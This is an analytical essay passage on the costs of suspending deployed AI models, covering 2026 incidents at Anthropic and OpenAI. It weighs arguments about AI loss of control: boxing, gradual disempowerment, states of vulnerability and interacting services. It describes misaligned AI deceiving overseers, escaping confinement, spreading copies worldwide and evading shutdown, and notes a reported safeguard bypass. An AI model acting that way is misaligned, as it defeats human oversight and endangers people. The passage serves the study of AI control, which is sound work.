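The US government forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5 for security reasons. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or the related Mythos 5. The controls took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

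The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days later. Users regained access the next day, so McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable from the market voluntarily.

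The suspension was fast but crude. American customers lost access under an order aimed at foreigners, and customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer than others to get it back. The suspension was also easier because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any business can have reorganised its work around it. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would have been much harder.

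Both sides used partial measures to end the dispute. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, more than 100 of them according to Bove. Anthropic also trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the filter blocks. Some users therefore get a weaker model for some requests, which disrupts them far less than losing Fable 5 entirely.

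Anthropic disputes that the technique was very dangerous. In its tests, less capable models from three developers found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. If that is right, *L* was close to zero, because anyone who wanted the result could have got it elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government also knew less on 12 June than Anthropic knew after two weeks of testing, and it can be sensible to suspend a model while someone checks a report, even if the check finds little.

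### Pauses before customers depend on a model

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 mostly affected its own researchers. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, the company disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after limited use by its staff revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed.

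A much broader interruption followed the compromise of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

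OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause had ended by the time the company announced it on 18 August, but its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

OpenAI chose these measures itself and reports "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving a sum. The technology site tbreak points out that the training pause didn't affect customers' use of existing models, so they had little reason to resist. The main criticism came from people who wanted OpenAI to do more. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the announcement "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own promises are enough without government supervision.

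Monitoring is a permanent cost. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. An operator who chooses to keep a risky system under closer watch should therefore compare *D* with the total cost of monitoring, which can exceed *D* after a few years.

In September OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. But Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. Perhaps OpenAI counts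 from the first run it stopped, and the press from the announcement.

Before resuming training with internet access barred, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test the new barriers, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore ended the pause largely on its own judgement that this was safe.

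Stopping a model before its release is easier still. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, Astra 6.1, because internal tests had found that it didn't meet safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Two days later, Google limited its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a restricted release and withheld it from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Both companies gave up revenue and perhaps some of their lead over competitors, but no member of the public had to find a replacement.

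An ordinary business can copy this on a small scale. If the retailer keeps its buyers at work during the agent's first six months, *D* stays near 100,000 dollars while the retailer knows least about the agent.

### A sudden failure in widely used software

No AI company has yet had to suddenly withdraw a system that large parts of the economy depended on. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives some idea of the disruption this could cause, although it did not involve AI agents. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers that installed it. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost the use of important systems.

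CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many crashed computers couldn't download the corrected version on their own, so technicians had to repair them by hand, which took some organisations days. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

An official considering a deliberate shutdown on that scale could use this figure as a rough *D*. If she thought a suspected fault was 10% likely to be real, a shutdown would be worthwhile only if she expected the fault, if real, to cause more than 54 billion dollars in preventable losses.

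The comparison probably overstates the cost of a planned withdrawal, since nobody had a chance to prepare and the update disabled whole computers. A retailer that withdraws its purchasing agent still has email and spreadsheets. But the comparison may also understate the cost. Once technicians had repaired a machine, its users could return to their usual work, whereas a retailer that no longer employs buyers has no staff who know how to take over the purchasing.

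### Whether another model can take over

All these costs would be lower if customers could switch models. A firm may depend heavily on AI without depending on any particular AI system, and several companies sell models that can read a price list and write to a supplier. The retailer's program already switches to another developer's model when the first is unavailable. If withdrawing one model means only a few days of checking the replacement's orders, *D* might be 50,000 dollars, and the retailer could act on a probability of 0.5% instead of 20%. Competition between developers would then make each model easier to withdraw.

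This seems right when a single model is retired. GPT-4o's users had GPT-5, and Fable 5's customers could go back to what they had used the week before. The argument is weaker if the same event also removes rival models, or if those rivals can't take on the extra work.

Competing models may share a flaw. Anthropic tested the Fable 5 technique and found the same behaviour in models from OpenAI and from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. The behaviour was apparently harmless, and Anthropic cited its presence in other companies' models as a reason not to worry. If it had been dangerous, its presence in all of these models would have been a reason to suspend them together.

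Even a modest number of shared causes makes the retailer much more likely to lose both models in the same year. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of being unavailable for a long period in any year. The retailer would lose both in the same year about once in 2,500 years if the causes are independent, but about once in 190 years if a quarter of the cases come from a flaw that affects both models.

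The flaw can also be in something that neither developer made. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a serious weakness in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's maintainers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version then. Two competing developers could easily both rely on such a tool, or rent servers from the same cloud company.

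A supplier can also become unavailable for political reasons. Bove reports that the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A customer that follows such a designation may have to drop a model that works well.

Substitution also depends on how much spare capacity the other models have. Suppose a developer withdraws a model that handles 40% of the work businesses give to AI models, and the others could each take on 10% more than they do now. Together they have room for another 6% of the total, so they could absorb only 15% of the displaced work. If the withdrawn model had handled 5% of the total, they could have absorbed all of it, so substitution works best for models whose withdrawal would cause the least disruption anyway.

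Human buyers are a more reliable substitute because they don't share a model's flaws and don't need space on its servers. They are also expensive. If two of them cost the retailer 150,000 dollars a year and reduce *D* by 1.9 million dollars, they pay for themselves when the chance of having to withdraw the agent in a given year is more than about 8%. A lower chance might still justify them, since they also let the retailer act sooner on weak evidence. But after three years without a withdrawal, the retailer will be tempted to cut them to save money.

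### Measures of last resort

The withdrawal rule assumes that someone can stop the system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. When it is impossible, he recommends investing in advance to restrict what an AI system could attack, since nothing would work afterwards. When it is extremely costly, he recommends active management, with automatic cut-offs (which he compares to circuit breakers) for accidental losses of control and measures that escalate step by step for adversarial ones.

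*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers the most extreme stage of that escalation. It assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three responses that the United States could in theory carry out quickly and alone, and finds none of them reliable.

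The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI system runs on. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to expose 10% of the world's land to strong pulses. Ordinary building materials would shield much of the equipment indoors, possibly including the most important data centres. Power grids might fail over huge areas, and other nuclear states could mistake the detonations for the start of an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. The detonations might also reduce people's ability to fight back more than they reduced the AI system's ability to harm people.

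A global internet shutdown would be less violent but very hard to achieve. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. No single government controls them all. Payments, public safety, traffic control and critical infrastructure also depend on the internet to varying degrees. Even a successful shutdown would only slow the AI system's spread. People would still have to find and remove the existing copies, and organise the search without the internet.

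Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the AI system for computing power or try to delete it. These would do less damage to everything else, and he thinks they are relatively more likely to work. But they are speculative, and a tool strong enough to defeat a capable opponent might itself escape control. (Restrictions that kept it obedient could also make it too weak.)

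Under the withdrawal rule, these measures have a very large *D* and a doubtful effect on *L*. Suppose an internet shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the threatened catastrophe and would have a one in five chance of preventing it. To justify the shutdown, the government would need to be more than 50% sure that the catastrophe was coming, and the AI system would be spreading while officials tried to reach that level of confidence.

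Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, which he thinks would usually be better when officials can identify specific targets. His findings therefore apply only when an AI system has spread so widely that no list of its copies is complete. They don't cover an agent that runs on one developer's servers, or even one with copies at a dozen known companies.

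He concludes that preventing this situation is essential and that governments should plan with partners in advance. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend broad emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Such planning could make less destructive responses possible, because officials in several countries can cut power to the right data centres on the same day only if they have already agreed who will do it and how to contact one another.

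## Weighing the arguments that integration raises the risk

Governments would need emergency plans like these only after ordinary precautions had failed. Several authors think that tool use and economic integration make such a failure more likely, but for quite different reasons, so a good reply to one argument may not answer another.

### Safe but useless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that nobody can keep a very advanced AI system harmless and also get much use out of it. They argue this in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers could put the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The system would then be safe, but it wouldn't cure cancer. In steps:

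1. An AI system is useful only if it affects the world.
2. Developers want very advanced AI for work that no human can do, and people can't fully check the results of such work.
3. A person who acts on advice she can't check serves as the system's hands.
4. So anyone who puts such a system to use also gives it a way to do things they don't want.

For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Alice, the only person who may talk to the system. To build a new technology from its instructions, she will have to do many things she doesn't understand. The system doesn't need to persuade her to do them, because following its instructions is her job. People often confuse this argument with the claim that a clever system could talk its way past any guard. Yudkowsky thinks it probably could do that too. He once played the AI in a private chat and persuaded another person to let him out, which cost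 that person a 20-dollar bet.

The argument depends on the second step, and the obvious reply is that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a 600-digit number may take longer than anyone can wait, but a laptop can multiply them instantly, so someone who receives the right pair doesn't have to trust the sender. Software can also check a formal mathematical proof line by line, or search a school timetable for clashes.

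Narrow channels can help too. The retailer could limit its purchasing agent to choosing among five offers that a human buyer has already approved. The worst the agent could do on any order is pick the worst of the five, which the buyer still considered acceptable. The retailer would keep part of the benefit of comparing prices but would still have to pay the buyer.

How well this reply works depends on the task. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could verify that a superhuman invention does what its maker claims "and nothing else". The last condition matters most, because a new drug might have effects beyond the one claimed, while a pair of prime factors has none. A trial can establish that the drug lowers blood pressure in 3,000 patients over a year, but not what it does to them after 20 years. A large computer program can pass every test its buyers thought of and still behave differently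 in a case they didn't think of. So the reply works well for proofs, timetables and choices among approved options, and less well for medicine, software and machinery, which are probably worth a lot more.

People already take drugs whose long-term effects nobody has fully checked, and this usually goes tolerably well. But the chemistry of an ordinary drug isn't designed to hide side effects, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares assume a designer with a strong incentive to deceive.

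A check is also useful only while someone can still carry it out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the skills needed for oversight. Their position paper draws on earlier work on automation, so it doesn't establish how fast this happens with AI agents. If they are right, the retailer's staff might be able to check a supplier contract in the agent's first year but not in its fifth, even if the contracts are no more complicated.

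### Competition between firms

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect developers to settle for narrow channels in any case, because a cautious developer would lose out to a more reckless one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe similar pressure on ordinary firms to delegate decisions to AI. Stix and colleagues expect it to loosen limits that operators set carefully at first. The common argument is roughly this:

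1. A firm that lets its agents do more without asking works faster or more cheaply than a firm that doesn't.
2. Customers move to the faster or cheaper firm.
3. No firm can count on its rivals to hold back.
4. So firms widen their agents' permissions, even when all of them would prefer that nobody did.

Suppose two retailers each make a profit of 10 million dollars a year while both keep their agents under tight limits. A retailer that loosens its limits takes 5 million in profit from a rival that hasn't, and loses 2 million on average to its own agent's mistakes. If both loosen, neither gains on the other, and both pay for the mistakes. Their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are:

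| | B keeps tight limits | B loosens its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps tight limits** | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 13 |
| **A loosens its limits** | A 13, B 5 | A 8, B 8 |

A earns 3 million more by loosening, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both loosen and earn 8 million each, when they would have earned 10 million each if neither had.

In this set-up, loosening an agent's permissions is profitable whenever the profit a retailer can take from a cautious rival (5 million) exceeds the cost of its own agent's mistakes (2 million). The first premise is in effect that the gain is usually larger, and the evidence for that is patchy. The shop that Andon Labs had an agent run lost money steadily, and a program with fixed rules beat four of the five agents in the *AutoVend* test. A software company might gain far more from delegation. Competition may therefore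 lead companies to widen agents' permissions in some industries but have little effect in others.

The law could also change what loosening costs a retailer. Suppose the agent's mistakes do 6 million dollars of damage a year, but 4 million of it falls on suppliers and customers. If the law made the retailer pay for all of it, A would end up with 9 million if it alone loosened its limits, compared with 10 million if both retailers kept theirs tight. If B loosened, A would end up with 4 million by loosening too and 5 million by keeping its limits tight. So both retailers would keep tight limits without any agreement.

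They might manage an agreement too, since they compete every year. If each retailer holds back for as long as the other does, and loosens for good once the other has, then loosening first earns a retailer an extra 3 million in the first year but loses it 2 million in every later year. Holding back is the better choice for any retailer that values a dollar of next year's profit at 60 cents or more today, as most would. But each has to be able to see what the other is doing, which is hard when an agent's permissions are settings on a private server. With 20 retailers instead of two, one would probably soon suspect another of loosening.

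*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, applies the argument to individual workers. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win because they are faster, while the assistants distort their users' judgement, important work could drift away from human values even though every team includes a human. The study doesn't treat deferring to an AI system as harmful in itself, but it suggests that a rule requiring a human on every team would be weak protection.

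### Gradual disempowerment

For Kulveit and colleagues, competition is only part of a larger process in which people lose influence over society as a whole.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
2. AI systems will come to do most of that work and thinking.
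3. Deliberate steering won't be enough once the need for people has gone.
4. The three systems influence one another, so a loss of influence over one weakens people's hold on the others.
5. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, although no AI system ever tries to seize power.

A government funded by income tax needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn an income, while one funded by oil needs them much less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe with these oil-funded "rentier states", and predicts that governments that tax AI capital instead of workers will likewise lose interest in their citizens.

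The comparison with oil states is suggestive but overstated. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has some of the best public services in the world. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found any oil, so the outcome may depend on which came first. The paper's advice fits that reading, since it recommends that governments pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so.

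The third premise carries most of the weight, and most of the published criticism concerns it.

**People would still own capital.** Tom Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people don't need wages to have money. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and owners of capital receive the other 40%. If machines did all the work and earned nothing, the owners would receive 100%. People as a whole would be no poorer, though a family without savings would have no income. Davidson adds that governments could tax any wages AI systems did earn, and that people with money would still decide which films and news get made because they would pay for them.

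He concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He calls his notes very rough, and guesses that all of humanity losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit replies that this kind of objection shifts the burden from one safeguard to another. When asked about lost wages, people answer that the state will redistribute money. When asked why the state would do that, they point to democratic culture, and if culture looks shaky they return to the economy or the government. Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable by itself, but argues that a declining need for people weakens all three safeguards together.

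Some arithmetic supports him here. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is less than 1%. If half of each one's risk comes from a cause they share, the chance is about 10%. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the shared part is anywhere near half.

**Leaders would keep control.** Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned and gave them honest warnings. They would have strong reasons to prevent this, and coordinating would be easier with so few people. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes the related suggestion that everyone could have an AI system that accepts its user's corrections and works as an extension of the user, like a prosthetic leg.

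Kulveit doubts that the most capable systems will belong to individuals. Companies and governments build them, so the systems will presumably serve those institutions. A tax authority's AI could be perfectly loyal to the tax authority and do nothing for taxpayers, or even for the minister nominally in charge. Davidson seems to have the stronger argument about the people at the very top, since ministers and chief executives can usually change an institution's course when their own survival is at stake. Kulveit's argument is stronger for nearly everyone else, because it makes little difference to people with no shares or office whether power has gone to a machine or to a small group of strangers.

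**The AI systems would have to collude.** The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), finds no real argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against humans, and expects decentralised ownership and lasting checks and balances instead. This objection partly misses Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because none of their premises involves collusion. But Cowen also observes that a single person has almost no bargaining power against everybody else combined, and that everybody else hardly ever gangs up on him. If he is right that weakness rarely leads to ruin, that casts doubt on their third premise. However, a lone person is protected by laws that other people, who do have bargaining power, want for themselves. Nobody knows how well those laws would last if hardly anyone had bargaining power.

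**Voters could stop it.** *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities called A-corps for AI agents, answers the worry by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People have these powers today, but Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose its effect without anyone abolishing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows that people could keep formal authority while losing real influence. But it counts that loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of reversing it. Depending on machines or delegating decisions doesn't meet that standard as long as people can still change the rules.

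**People would resist.** Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, meaning that they treat technology as the main force and people as passive. In their account, feedback only makes things worse. In real societies, people interpret events, organise and fight back, and they may do so before the technology arrives. Expectations can also change outcomes, as in a bank run, when enough customers believe a sound bank will fail and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and serious conflict rather than the smooth decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

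This criticism seems right about the smoothness. But how well resistance works depends partly on how much employers still need people, which is the thing in dispute. A strike succeeds because the employer needs the strikers, so strikes that are powerful when AI has replaced a tenth of a workforce would be weak once it has replaced nine tenths. The same problem affects Davidson's suggestion that society can wait and respond to gradual disempowerment as it appears. After waiting, people would understand the problem much better but might have less power to do anything about it.

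### A state of vulnerability

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss with no single moment of failure, whereas Stix and colleagues describe a slow build-up followed by a sudden failure.

1. AI systems will become more capable, and commercial and strategic pressure will give them wider access to more sensitive places.
2. Eventually some system will have, or be able to obtain, enough access and ability to cause loss of control. This is the "state of vulnerability".
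3. From then on, a catalyst is sufficient. The catalyst can be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the system fails for some other reason.
4. It is highly improbable that no catalyst will ever occur.
5. Society should therefore assume that loss of control will eventually follow.

Loss of control here covers only their bounded and strict categories, so a brief and inexpensive incident doesn't count. They reach the fourth step by pointing out that nobody can rule out malfunctions, since people often learn that a fault was possible only when it occurs. Their example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. When users asked what a certain rare string of characters meant, the model explained the word "distribute" instead.

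That fault was odd and harmless, which points to a gap in the argument. Stix and colleagues define the state of vulnerability as one in which a catalyst is enough to set off a disaster, so the third step is true by definition. The argument then depends on what counts as a catalyst. If any malfunction counts, the fourth step is nearly certain, but hardly any real system would be so fragile that a confused answer about one word could set off a disaster. If only serious malfunctions count, vulnerable systems are easier to imagine, but the fourth step no longer follows from the fact that all complicated software has faults.

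Let *m* be the number of malfunctions a year in systems with dangerous levels of access, and *s* the share of them that cause loss of control before anyone can intervene. The expected number of disasters a year is *ms*. Stix and colleagues make a good case that *m* isn't zero. But with 1,000 malfunctions a year, we should expect ten disasters a year if *s* is 1%, and one every thousand years if *s* is one in a million. Stix and colleagues deliberately don't quantify the risk, so their argument doesn't help to choose between these figures.

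Whether a disaster is almost certain to happen eventually also depends on how quickly the annual risk falls. A steady risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of disaster within a century, and the chance approaches certainty after that. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year because operators learn from small failures, the chance that the disaster ever happens is slightly under 10%. Aviation has followed something like the second pattern. Engines still fail, but airliners can usually land safely with one engine out, and investigators try to prevent the same fault from bringing down a second aircraft.

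Stix and colleagues answer that every new model, tool or permission changes the risk, so lessons from the last system may not apply to the next, and each deployment brings a new chance of failure. This is a fair point, because the industry replaces its models every few months. A fault in a widely used model can also appear in every copy at once, while an engine usually fails on one aircraft at a time. The yearly risk might therefore not fall at all.

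Their conclusion is less fatalistic than the steps suggest. They think layers of safeguards could hold a vulnerable society in "suspended" loss of control, perhaps indefinitely. This fits awkwardly with their definition of suspension, under which the loss will happen at some future point. They also use the precautionary principle to move from "nobody can prove that this is safe" to "assume that it will fail." The principle is a reasonable rule for acting under uncertainty when the possible loss is enormous, but it doesn't make failure likely, so the argument doesn't support reading the fifth step as a forecast.

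### Services that nobody governs as a whole

Stix and colleagues' argument could apply to a single AI system with a single owner. Schneider is worried about what happens between owners. Her "megasystem control problem" concerns large groups of AI services that interact online, and it can be set out like this:

1. Rival companies and governments build AI services for competing purposes, and don't design them to work together safely.
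2. These services increasingly interact with one another.
3. The interactions produce behaviour that nobody would expect from studying the services one at a time.
4. No company or government has authority over the whole.
5. So harmful behaviour can arise that no owner is able to control.

Schneider compares studying one chatbot to studying one bird to understand a flock. In the third step, she relies on what philosophers call weak emergence, where the behaviour of a whole is surprising given the rules its parts follow, but still consistent with those rules. Her evidence includes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated players learned to stockpile objects in a game of hide-and-seek. The experiment provides little support for a claim about the whole internet, because OpenAI had set the teams against each other in a small closed world.

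*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) supports the second and fourth steps with different arguments. As agents become more autonomous, they may act for different users, organisations or other agents, and those who deal with them may not know their objectives. The paper also says it is a crucial open question how many agents one human expert can oversee without tiring or making too many errors. Schneider's network identification problem makes oversight harder still, since an overseer may not know which services belong to the group.

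The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, is a much better example than hide-and-seek because it involved real programs with different owners and real money. An investment firm wanted to sell a large number of E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how the firm's program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed these sales for about nine minutes and then began to sell heavily too. Their selling raised the trading volume, which made the firm's program sell faster.

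Trading volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. For about a minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's rule was to sell 1,800 in the next, even if most of those trades were the same contracts being resold. The firm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

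The regulators found no market manipulation, according to a New York Times report quoted by Drum (2010). Each program apparently did what its owner set it up to do. Someone who examined only the selling program would have found a slightly crude rule and probably nothing worse, which is Schneider's point.

The way the fall stopped fits her argument less well. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in E-Mini contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then recovered. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own safeguard, but SEC (2010) slides from a regulators' meeting that May also place the start of the rebound at the pause.

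The exchange didn't own any of the trading programs, and it didn't need to find out which one was causing the trouble. FOW reports that the original selling program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. Five seconds was also too short for anyone to work out what was happening, so the pause seems to have helped mainly by interrupting the loop. Schneider's fifth step therefore doesn't follow from the fourth, because a simple measure at one shared point limited the damage even though nobody governed the whole system.

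That reply applies to other groups of services only if they have such a point too. Every E-Mini order went through one exchange, which had a clear sign of trouble (a violent price movement) and the authority to act on it automatically. Individual shares trade in many places, and the pause in E-Mini trading didn't prevent a separate crisis that began at about 2:45, in which some shares sold for a penny. An advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if big news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

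The open web has no exchange that every message between agents must pass through. Payment networks and large cloud companies come closest, and a payment network could plausibly pause two purchasing agents that had driven a price to ten times its usual level. Deciding what should trigger a pause would be much harder when agents are exchanging advice, software or rumours. Pauses are also useful only for some problems, since they can stop a price from falling further but can't make a published secret private again.

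### Which arguments need a misaligned AI

The first argument depends on the system being misaligned. Alice can safely follow advice she doesn't understand if the system giving it has aims she would share. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alignment could work in principle, but they object to keeping a misaligned system in a box and expecting good results from it.

Stix and colleagues' argument formally works with either catalyst, malfunction or misalignment, but misalignment is more dangerous. A system that is only malfunctioning doesn't look for another route when somebody blocks the first, and it doesn't hide the evidence. Malfunctions could still cause enormous damage in a power grid or a weapons system, where a few minutes may be enough. Elsewhere people would normally have time to notice and intervene, so most of the argument that a disaster could continue despite people's efforts to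 stop it depends on misalignment.

Schneider's argument doesn't require misaligned AI, and the programs of 2010 had no aims of their own that could be misaligned. The argument from competition doesn't require it either, but competition doesn't cause loss of control by itself. Other arguments use it as a premise because it explains why AI systems would gain so much access and why firms would stop employing people who could do the work without those systems.

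Gradual disempowerment is the disputed case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' account. Davidson thinks that the version in which everyone loses power needs at least moderately misaligned AI. Some of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the system's owner approves of, a society full of aligned systems could still leave most people without influence. But if it means serving people in general, gradual disempowerment would itself be evidence of misalignment, and Davidson would be right almost by definition.

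A developer that somehow proved its model free of misalignment would therefore answer the first argument and weaken the one about vulnerability. But the two retailers would still have the same reasons to loosen their limits, however thoroughly the model was tested. Changing those reasons would require a liability law or a way for the retailers to check on each other.

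## Weighing the arguments that integration leaves the risk unchanged or lowers it

The two retailers loosen their agents' limits because each expects to profit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think organisations usually have better reasons to hold back. If they are right, AI systems will gain power over the economy slowly enough for people to keep control of it.

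### Slow adoption and ordinary safety practice

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

One argument that integration doesn't raise the risk separates what a model can do from the power it has. A developer can make a model better at handling money, but somebody else has to give it a bank account. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, its use in a product, and the spread of that product. Language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and the spread begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps. He sees a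 big gap between models and products, and tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

New technology can take a very long time to spread. Factory owners needed about four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to rearrange their buildings and work around the new machines. Hospitals and power companies have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, since they fear accidents, lawsuits and regulators. By the time they hand real authority to an AI system, their staff should have seen many small failures and learned to limit the damage.

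The adoption figures support this only in part. Nearly half of US workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, and it had spread much faster than electric motors did, but this is weak evidence of how many organisations have given an agent money or authority. The US banks that are restricting their own agents' access are behaving as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

But slow adoption on average doesn't rule out reckless adoption by a few. If 1% of a country's six million firms gave their agents wide permissions and little supervision, that would be 60,000 firms. Adoption that starts slowly can also become widespread within a few years. If the share of firms with such agents began at 1% and doubled every year, it would be only 8% after three years, but 64% after six. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually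 at first, but it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

The incidents of 2026 put the claim about safety practice under strain, and Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI didn't protect itself adequately, and they think known methods would have prevented the compromise of Hugging Face. However, they don't regard the control of AI agents as a solved problem. As agents become more capable, people will stay in control only if they

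- pay for research into better methods,
- turn existing research into tools that companies can use, and
- change how companies are run, so that staff actually use those tools.

They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They are cautiously optimistic that, with the right investment and policies, control can keep pace.

This makes the argument more conditional than it first appears. If known methods would have prevented the compromise, a company with far more money and expertise than most future users of agents failed to apply them. Still, a developer racing to train models seems a poor guide to how a bank will behave. The argument is probably right about banks and hospitals, but it is much weaker for lightly regulated firms whose mistakes mostly harm other people, at least until the liability law passes.

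### Many limited services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler doubts that people need a general agent. He observes that customers want results, such as a translated contract or a bridge design. A specialised service can deliver each result with a defined task, budget and deadline. He thinks a large enough collection of services could do whatever a single general agent could, including developing new services, so nobody would have to build a system that pursues its own long-term aims across many fields.

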